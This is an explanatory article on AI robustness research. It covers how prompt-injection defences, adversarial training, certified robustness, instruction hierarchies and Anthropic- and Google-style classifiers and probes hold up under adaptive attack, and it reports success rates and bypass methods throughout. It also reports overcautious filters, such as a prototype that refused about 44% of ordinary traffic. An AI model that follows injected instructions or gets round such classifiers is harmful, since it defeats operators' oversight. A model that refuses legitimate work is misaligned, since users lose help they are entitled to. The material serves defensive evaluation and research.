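Repetition alone could explain much of the rise. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent tries, which is close to Gemini's result. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate comparison on three scenarios, in which every attacker had 15 attempts but only some could see what had happened in earlier ones. Attackers with this history won 13 of 36 contests and those without it won none, so learning from failure clearly mattered in these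 scenarios.

Memory of the conversation also helped defenders. In another comparison, attackers won 57% of contests against defenders without it and 31% against defenders with it. Attackers who can keep opening new sessions remove that advantage, unless the provider links the sessions.

The benchmark also helps to explain why lists of old attacks make weak tests. When the researchers replayed 62 successful attack sequences, the sequences worked in 67% of trials on the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% of trials on the other models. A static test of a new model consists mostly of attacks found on other models, so it can produce a low success rate even if the new model is no harder to attack.

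### When the attacker improves

A defence can pass an adaptive test and still fail later, because attackers improve. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that static prompt injections had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Attacks that people wrote for a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. The Google DeepMind team asked whether this meant the problem was solved.

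Researchers built 100 scenarios in which the injected instruction asked for a harmless but irrelevant action, so that a model could not pass just by recognising harm. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario when older Gemini models attacked it with 150 tries per scenario. When Argon was the attacker, it broke 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 tries and 34 within the full 320. The researchers had switched off the filters and other defences that normally surround Gemini, so these results are for the model alone. In a small test with those defences on, an adaptive attacker broke 6 of 80 scenarios on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 tries.

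### Does "breakable" mean "worthless"?

Nasr and colleagues give their attackers ample computing power and say they are not studying how hard each defence is to break. This approach is standard in cryptography, where a cipher is a failure if someone can break it in a day on rented machines. But a defence that takes every attacker a day to break can be valuable if most of them would give up after a minute.

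Data from Nasr and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much defences raise the cost of an attack. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, a successful search took a median of 13 tries. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching each raised the median to 14. At a hypothetical 10 cents a try, that adds 10 cents to the cost of an attack, so these two defences did almost nothing for Gemini even by the more lenient standard. PIGuard, a filter, raised the median to 46 tries and held the success rate to 71%. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%, which few businesses would accept. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

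Some defences survive adaptive tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets, but a defence that used ordinary program code to check each answer before delivery leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Nasr and colleagues left out agents that commit to a plan before reading any untrusted text, because the attacks were certain to fail in most of the scenarios. Their results are therefore little guide to how well defences work when they limit what a deceived model can do.

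A broader objection is that adaptive tests are designed around the wrong kind of attacker. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that criminals mostly use simple tricks. They report in their conference slides that they searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case involving adversarial examples. They also looked at about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 for which a security company's detector gave uncertain results. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and some of the rest used tricks known for decades. They conclude that a defence can be worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

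More recent evidence supports this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work by Apruzzese for the claim that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. SecurityWeek reported that Google scanned the web for prompt injections this year and found none that were particularly sophisticated.

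This evidence has gaps, since an attack that fools a detector completely may never reach an incident database. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues consider whether real attackers compute gradients and conclude, "We cannot prove it (yet)". The argument is also weaker for language models than for images, because people can attack a language model without computing gradients. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition typed ordinary text into a box and watched what the agent did. Attackers also have no reason to use sophisticated methods while simple ones work. Google expects more sophisticated attempts soon because criminals are automating their work with AI agents, "bringing down the cost of attack", as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

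Static tests give a reasonable estimate of how well a defence will work against people who copy published attacks. They can't show how much effort a determined attacker would need to break it, or how long it will last once someone has a good reason to study it.

### What a credible test needs

A credible test starts with a threat model, gives the attackers full details of the defence, and uses attacks adapted to it. Nasr and colleagues recommend that inventors try to break their own defences, since they are well placed to find the weaknesses, and then make it easy for outsiders to try. *MINE* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, let through 4.8% of adaptive attacks on one dataset and 23.2% on another, but its inventors designed the attacks, and outsiders with more interest in breaking it might do better. The attackers should include both people and programs, as long as people find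 weaknesses that programs miss.

Testers also need to check that their attack is strong. An adaptive attack should never do worse than a static one, because an attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the static attack. But the adaptive attack did do worse in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), which tested Progent, a defence that checks an agent's actions against a policy. Static attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Their disguise for the malicious instruction probably also made the agent less likely to follow it.

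Athalye and colleagues list similar warning signs for image classifiers. For example, something is wrong with the test if attackers do worse when they know more, or if allowing larger changes to the image doesn't increase their success. However, passing this checklist doesn't prove that a defence is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences that merely hide the gradient don't show these signs.

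The results should include the attacker's success rate after different numbers of attempts, the same figures for the undefended system, and the defence's effect on ordinary work. Progent, for instance, reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%. Averages should be broken down because they can hide opposite weaknesses. In a larger follow-up by Jain and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 revealed a secret in 30 of 60 contests and never accepted a forged claim of authority, while Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed the secret in 3 and accepted the forged claim in 26.

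If a model judges the answers, people need to check a sample of its verdicts. The judge should also be independent of the defence. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence that filters its answers with the same judge would get a perfect score, whatever it let through.

To measure the resources an attack takes, a test must also record time, money and human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at four top security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted labour. The number of queries is a poor substitute. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first.

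Finally, a result needs a date, the exact version of the system and a description of the attacker. Companies update their models without announcing it, and a new attacker can make an old result obsolete even if the defence hasn't changed. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted in 82% of scenarios when the attacker was a copy of itself, and in 31% when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon.

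## How far can a model be trained to resist attack?

Training can make a model several times harder to attack, but nobody has trained one that resists every attack, even for a task as simple as recognising tiny pictures. The most successful method for images is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples generated during training. Developers now use versions of this method on language models, where the results are harder to interpret.

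### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the model's average error small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the error small after an attacker has made the most damaging change allowed to each image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the problem as

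min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds 8/255 in size

Here x is an image, y its correct label and δ the attacker's change. The model f has parameters θ, and the loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. E is the average over the training images. The attacker chooses δ to make the loss as large as possible, and the defender chooses θ to make that worst-case loss as small as possible.

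One training step might start with a photograph of a horse. The training program adds a small random change, computes the gradient and moves every pixel by 2/255 in the direction that increases the loss. If a pixel ends up more than 8/255 from its original value, the program moves it back to that limit. After ten such rounds the picture still looks like a horse, but the model may classify it as a deer. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to move its output for the altered picture towards "horse". The next step needs new attacks because the model has changed. Such a training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

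The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes such as cats and ships. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model on 300 million synthetic pictures of this kind. Its robust accuracy, the share of test pictures it classified correctly under attack, was about 74%. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28% without retraining. It replaces small fluctuations in the model's internal signals with the average value, so that an attacker can't exploit them. It also blocks the gradient for those signals. Other defences that did this have looked stronger than they were, so an attack designed for this model might lower the figure.

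The record still stood in July, when Bunzel (2026) compared the 186 models on the main robustness leaderboard with undefended ones in *VanillaBench*. The record-holder classifies 93.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the best undefended model 99.5%. This gap of 5.9 percentage points means 640 mistakes in 10,000 pictures instead of 50. Part of it comes from the older designs that robustness researchers tend to use. On average, robust CIFAR-10 models trail the best undefended model by 12.0 points, but undefended models of the same or a similar design by 7.6.

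Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. An attack within the 8/255 limit can reduce an undefended model's accuracy to zero, as it did for an ordinary network in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). If every attack on the undefended model succeeds, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of the pictures it sees. Few systems face that many attacks, but this comparison counts all mistakes equally, and an attacker chooses the pictures where a mistake does the most damage.

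Adversarial training also protects a model mainly against the kinds of changes used in training. A model trained to withstand faint changes across a whole picture may still misread a stop sign that has a sticker on it.

### Why the image problem remains unsolved

More computing power would improve robustness only slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Even reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

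In a small study, people also classified about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly, because the attack had changed the rest so much that their original labels no longer fitted. The best model scores about 25 points below perfect on these pictures but only about 15 points below people, so part of its apparent failure comes from the test.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the rest. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. They estimated that the pictures an ordinary network confidently classifies as "cat" occupy about 3,060 dimensions. Photographs of real cats vary in only about 20. The network's "cat" region therefore fills almost the whole space, including pictures that look like noise to a person, and any photograph of a dog is close to some point in it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were more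 robust, but even the most robust were far from the human figure.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the estimate of 20 leaves out drawings and badly blurred photographs that people also recognise as cats. The link across 18 networks is also only a correlation. Still, it helps explain why blocking one attack at a time has worked so badly, since every picture has an enormous number of close variants that a model gets wrong.

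### Proofs from random noise

Robust accuracy shows only that certain attacks failed, whereas randomized smoothing gives a proof of resistance. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that works with any image classifier. The method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the classifier on each copy, and uses the most common answer. If the classifier gives that answer for most of the noisy copies, no small change to the original picture can change the most common answer.

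With two classes, the majority answer is certain to stay the same for any change smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and p is the share of noisy copies that get the majority answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that would still label 90% of the noisy copies "cat". Its boundary between "cat" and "dog" is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change, so all of the change pushes copies towards the wrong side. The boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the original picture, which here is a distance of 0.64. A change of that size moves the centre of the cloud of copies onto the boundary, leaving half of them on each side. With any smaller change, the classifier still labels most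 of the copies "cat".

Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, an attacker limited to a change of size 0.64 could change one pixel by 163, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 each. More noise would allow a larger radius if p stayed the same, but it also obscures the picture, which lowers p. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

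| Radius | Photographs classified correctly with a proof | Ordinary accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Each certificate applies to one picture and guarantees that small changes to it won't change the model's answer, though that answer may be wrong. It doesn't cover larger changes, such as photographing the same animal from another angle. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling, which requires the defender to run the model many times per picture. The guarantee holds with a high probability that the user chooses.

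Text presents a more basic problem because a word, unlike the brightness of a pixel, can't be changed by a hundredth. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) therefore calls the usual noise ill-defined for words. Researchers have tried changing characters or tokens at random instead. SmoothLLM, an early method, alters characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the model's answers. Its proof assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed, which *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found rarely holds in practice. That paper assumes only that the jailbreak fails with high probability after those changes, which gives a weaker guarantee.

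Even a sound certificate for text covers very little. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certified a harmful-prompt detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. An attacker who rewords a sentence changes more than that. Counting changes is also a poor way to measure meaning, since removing "not" from "do not delete the files" reverses the instruction. For models that take both images and text, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies only the image, so an attacker can still attack through the text.

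### Training language models

Developers of language models usually start with refusal training. They show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, then reward it for refusing similar requests and helping with harmless ones. Gradient-based search for new attacks works less well on text than on images, so developers train largely on attacks that people have already found. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a game of "whack-a-mole", because attackers respond by finding new attacks.

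#### Deciding whose instructions count

Another approach is to teach the model an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of the people and sources that give it instructions. Wallace and colleagues proposed this in 2024 and trained GPT-3.5 on invented examples of conflicting instructions. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that ranks the company that provides the model highest, followed by the developer of the application, the user, and finally the output of tools, such as a web page.

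The model starts with the answers that the highest-ranked instruction allows. It then goes down the ranking and narrows the choice with each instruction, but ignores any instruction that would leave no possible answer. Suppose a developer requires English, a user asks for a poem, and a web page contains an instruction to answer in French. The first two instructions leave only English poems, so the model ignores the third.

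Many prompt injections break this ranking, but some don't. If the web page asks for a line praising a brand of soup, an English poem that praises the soup follows every instruction, so the rule as written would allow it. This is a reason to train models to ignore all instructions inside data, which *IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists as one way to strengthen a hierarchy.

The model also has to be able to identify the source of each piece of text. One technique adds a learned marker to every token to indicate its source. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that these markers mostly changed how readily a model refused, rather than how accurately it resolved conflicts.

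Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts simple enough for a short program to mark, for example by checking whether the model had revealed a secret PIN. At each step, an attacker model wrote a message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it within a fixed number of tries. The attacks therefore adapted as the model changed, as in adversarial training for images. The program then marked several of GPT-5-Mini's answers to the final message, and training reinforced the ones that passed.

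A model can pass such tests by refusing everything, so the researchers added harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing them as failure. When they left these requests out, the model resisted slightly more attacks, but its helpfulness score on difficult safety conversations fell from 77% to 61%.

The best evidence comes from 127 paid testers, who could revise their attacks and usually competed for a $510 bounty. They succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per assignment against the trained model (52, compared with 33). They needed about 91 attempts per success before training and 448 after, nearly five times as many. The assignments resembled the training tasks, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks. When OpenAI trained an attacker model specifically against the finished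 version, the attacker's success rate kept rising.

The improvement came with little loss of ordinary ability. Scores in science and mathematics hardly changed, but judges preferred the model to an older one, o1, in 66% of chats, down from 71%.

#### Practising on known attacks

StruQ (short for "structured queries"), SecAlign and circuit breakers train models on collections of attacks made with simple rules and automated searches. StruQ and SecAlign target prompt injection by teaching the model to carry on with the user's task when the accompanying data contains other instructions. Circuit breakers target jailbreaks. All three did well on familiar attacks, but adaptive attacks later succeeded at least 96% of the time against each.

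Nasr and colleagues attribute this to the fixed collections. The developers had solved the attacker's half of the formula in advance, for an earlier model, and the trained model had different weaknesses. Image researchers had found years before that adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when each step searched for new attacks. Guo and colleagues' method does this, which may be why it kept some of its benefit against human attackers who adapted.

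#### Reasoning about the rules

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can recall the relevant policy and compare the request with it, whereas older models had to answer immediately. Developers can teach the policy in training or put it in the prompt. With a written safety policy in the prompt, Guo and colleagues' trained model behaved unsafely in 0.7% of difficult test conversations, compared with 6.6% for the original.

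Zaremba and colleagues, also at OpenAI, compare the model to a judge applying a law. The law must exist, and the judge must know it and be able to tell it from the parties' arguments. Longer deliberation helps only with applying the law to an unfamiliar case.

### Do size and reasoning time raise the cost?

Making a model larger does little by itself to help it resist attack. Zaremba and colleagues cite Howe and colleagues (2024), who found that larger language models without defensive training tended to be slightly more robust, but not reliably. They also cite a comparison in which models trained with more computation did worse on jailbreak tests. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tested vision models with 21 million to 300 million parameters and found that size alone gave no protection. This is consistent with the weak relationship between capability and resistance found in the UK AI Security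 Institute's competition.

Larger models resist attack better when developers also use adversarial training. Zaremba and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues trained a vision model with about a billion parameters on some 5 billion examples. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet was 71%, more than ten points above earlier models, though the attacker could change each pixel by only 4/255, half the limit used for CIFAR-10. It classified 83.9% of ordinary photographs correctly, while the best undefended model in Bunzel's comparison reached 91.0%.

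Longer reasoning has given more promising results on text. Zaremba and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without training them against the attacks. In one set of tests, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage, which the attacker used to try to make them answer "42". As the models reasoned for longer, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero. The same happened when the models looked up facts on a web page full of planted instructions. Reasoning also improves ordinary performance, which adversarial training usually reduces.

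The benefit of more reasoning largely disappeared when the rules were vague, because attackers seeking harmful information often found a wording that the model could answer without clearly breaking the policy. Even human evaluators often disagreed about whether the answers were violations.

Longer reasoning also helped only a little against altered pictures. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) points out that a set of adversarial pictures fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and 39% of the time with the longest reasoning that Zaremba and colleagues reported. An attacker would need an average of 2.6 pictures per success instead of 2.2.

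McDonald and colleagues suspected that a model can't reason its way out of an attack if it misperceives the picture. To test this, they told three models to ignore any text in a picture, then altered the picture to make the models repeat an insult written in it. A higher score meant that a model was further from producing the insult. After 300 rounds of attack, the model with extensive adversarial training scored 12.4 without the instruction and 21.1 with it. The model with moderate training scored about the same either way (7.0 and 7.2), and the model with none repeated the insult. So reasoning and instructions seem to multiply the robustness that training has already provided, and can't replace it.

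Reasoning time also costs the defender money. A provider that makes its model reason for ten times as long pays for the extra computation on every request, including those from honest users, unless it can tell which requests are suspicious.

### Is complete robustness possible?

The image results are the main reason for pessimism. Even when attackers may make only faint changes to tiny pictures from ten classes, the best model still fails on a quarter of them. Rando and colleagues argue that if researchers can't solve such narrow, well-defined problems, they have little hope of solving broader ones. Salvatore and colleagues likewise expect that controlling a model's behaviour across all possible text and images may be even harder than getting it to recognise images correctly.

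A general model also has no agreed list of correct answers. An image classifier can in principle label every picture of a cat correctly, but a student and a poisoner may ask a general model a chemistry question in identical words. Training cannot teach the model to tell these requests apart, so it must either refuse the student or help the poisoner.

Rando and colleagues report that some researchers are more hopeful about jailbreaks. An image classifier must output "cat" for some images, so training can't remove that answer. But a language model never needs to give instructions for a nerve agent, and preventing an output everywhere might be easier than allowing it only sometimes. This reasoning works for the few subjects that nobody needs help with, but not for prompt injection, because an assistant should send an email when its user asks it to, but not when the instruction comes from a stranger's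 web page.

Partial robustness still removes cheap attacks. The fraudster's $10,000 method works one time in ten, for an expected gain of $5 per target. If training cut the success rate to one in fifty, roughly the fivefold improvement that Guo and colleagues measured, the expected gain would fall to 20 cents per target. The fraudster would need 50,000 targets to break even instead of 2,000, and after 20,000 would be $6,000 behind instead of $90,000 ahead.

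The same improvement would barely slow an attacker who needs only one success. At a hypothetical 10 cents per try, an increase from 91 automated attempts to 448 would raise the cost from about $9 to about $45.

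## What do filters around the model add?

Filters add a second obstacle, because an attacker has to get a harmful answer out of the model and then past a classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested a random sample of prompts from a jailbreaking contest on several versions of one system. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on the ordinary model. A filter on requests reduced this to 2%, and adding a filter on answers reduced it to 0.5%.

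On these prompts, the filters cut the attacker's success rate by a factor of 28, while safety training had barely changed it. Even the unprotected model gave few harmful answers, probably because the contestants were attacking a filtered system and had worded many questions to look harmless.

### Kinds of filter

An input classifier checks the request before the model answers. An output classifier checks the answer, usually while the model is still writing it. An exchange classifier checks the answer together with the request, because an instruction like "heat it gently for an hour" is harmless in a reply about soup but may be harmful in a reply about explosives.

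These classifiers are separate models that process text. A probe is a small formula that estimates whether an exchange is harmful from the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes for each token and normally discards. Because the main model has already computed these numbers, a probe needs very little extra computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

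Every filter produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks the exchange. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate requests, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Sharma and colleagues built their filters in four steps. They first wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted kinds include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and the restricted kinds include acquiring restricted chemicals. The permitted categories help stop the classifier from flagging all chemistry.

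Next, a language model without safety training generated requests and answers in each category. Other programs translated and paraphrased these examples, and added both known jailbreaks and new machine-written ones. The researchers also mixed in harmless conversations from contractors. Because the examples are generated from written rules, a developer can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new data, without waiting to collect real attacks.

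The researchers then trained two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. The answer classifier gives a score after every token, predicting whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. This lets users read an answer as the model writes it, though the system can't take back anything it has already shown.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a contest with bounties of up to $15,000, and about 183 took an active part. They had to find one jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total, with a central estimate of 4,720. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. No participant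 got answers with detail similar to the unprotected model's for more than six questions, even across all their reports.

Many of the best attempts exploited the marking scheme. Some participants submitted very long answers that earned marks by including a lot of material, so some high-scoring answers were probably of little practical use. The contest also exposed a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this fault.

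The prototype's main drawback was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impossible to sell. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a second version with more permitted categories, a smaller classifier model and new thresholds. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and needed 23.7% more computation than the unfiltered model. Anthropic reports that the filters reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests.

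The contest results and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems. One version withstood thousands of hours of human attack but was impractical. The version with the low refusal rate was practical, but it had passed only automated tests, which included some new jailbreaks. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers had found one universal jailbreak.

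Partial protection might still matter for a project with many steps. The best contestant got six answers out of ten, which Sharma and colleagues treated as a 60% chance of getting detailed help with any one step. If a project needed ten such steps and the chances were independent, the attacker would get detailed help with all ten only about 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues offer this kind of calculation only as an illustration. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a method that works on one often works on the next.

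Filters protect only the topics their rules cover. This probably partly explains why, as Davies described, the same model took far less time to jailbreak on other harmful topics than on biological misuse.

### How the 2026 version became cheaper

Further testing showed that attackers could get past the 2025 filters by exploiting the separation between the input and output classifiers. Two of these attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. An attacker who gets past the filters may therefore get less useful answers. But the difference between the two scores suggests that a better attack might reduce the model's performance even less.

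Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, changed the design in three stages.

#### One classifier for the whole exchange

The first change was to replace the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which scores the request and then rescores the growing conversation as the model writes. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks against the older design, taking an average of 27 hours each, and one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. The new design needed 50% more computation because a larger model checked every answer.

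#### A cheap screen before the expensive check

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. Suppose the cheap screen costs 1 unit per exchange and the expensive check costs 50. If the screen escalates 5% of exchanges, the average cost is

1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units

Running the compute-intensive check on every exchange would take 50 units of computation, about 14 times as much as screening first. The screen can produce many false positives, since each one uses some extra computation but doesn't block an honest user. It must not miss attacks, though, because the second check never runs on exchanges that the screen lets through.

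In Anthropic's first cascade, the screening model took about a third as much computation to run as the second model and escalated roughly 10% of traffic to it. The cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, though much of that reduction came from a newer, more efficient second model.

#### A probe as the screen

The last change was to use a linear probe as the screen. For each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. During training, it averages these sums over 16 tokens, so one odd word is less likely to trigger it.

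Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is difficult because each label describes a complete exchange. Suppose two answers open with the same paragraph on laboratory safety, and only one goes on to give forbidden instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's error by

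exp(z/τ)

where z is the averaged sum and τ is a setting that controls how strongly the weights differ. Tokens that score as harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can treat the safety paragraph as harmless in both answers. A high score anywhere in a harmless answer gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a separate exchange classifier runs. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Combining them works better than using either alone, because their mistakes overlap less than those of two text classifiers do. This is evidence for defence in depth, which depends on layers that make different mistakes.

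The table compares the four designs. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computation compared with the older design | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
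| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier, and Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of the computation used to run the model.

The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the oldest and newest designs were equally robust, the newest would still do this well by luck about 15% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, and luck alone would produce such a large difference from the oldest design only about 4% of the time. But the bounties and questions also changed between some of the tests.

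In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got the final design to answer all eight questions. But this kind of contest can miss attacks. Participants also failed to find a jailbreak that got the two-stage cascade to answer every question in full detail, yet experts outside the bounty programme broke it with universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that began in December 2025. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the earlier 0.38%. But in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Much of the drop from 0.38% therefore came from something other than the cascade and the probe.

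### Probes at other companies

Google also uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that earlier designs worked poorly on long inputs. New designs dealt with that problem, but the probes also needed more varied training data to work across many kinds of conversation. As at Anthropic, combining probes with a language model that checks text gave the best accuracy with little compute.

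Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam. Their probe carries a running memory of the conversation from token to token. They also labelled each chunk of a conversation separately, so that a harmful request followed by a refusal counts as one harmful chunk and one safe one. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a large language model that checked the text. The researchers set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. These sessions were deliberately difficult, so the false-positive rate for ordinary customers should be lower.

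In a replay of attacks that had been adapted to Beam, adding the probe cut the estimated attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. This was a static test of the probe, because the attackers had no chance to adapt to it.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests and 100 are attacks. A filter that detects 95% of attacks flags 95 of them. If it also flags 0.05% of the 999,900 honest requests, that adds about 500 false alarms, so only 16% of the roughly 595 flagged requests are attacks.

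In general, the share of flags that are attacks is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the share of requests that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. Perfect detection would raise the share in this example only from 16% to 17%. Halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 28%. With a false-positive rate of 0.38%, there would be about 3,800 false alarms, and only 2.4% of the flags would be attacks.

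A single flag may justify withholding an answer, but it is poor evidence for banning a customer or calling the police. Human reviewers who checked every flag would read roughly five innocent people's conversations for each attack they found.

False alarms also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. Even if the false-alarm rate is 0.05% across all users, it can be much higher among chemists.

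### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

Developers can also block harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier triggered, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. The company said that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

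Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, harmful requests start at 70, and the system blocks everything above 40. An attacker finds a disguise that lowers any score by 20 points. A harmless request that should score 55 now scores 35 and gets through, but a harmful one that should score 80 now scores 60, so the system still blocks it. The jailbreak works but gives the attacker nothing dangerous. If the threshold were 70, the same disguise would let the harmful request through.

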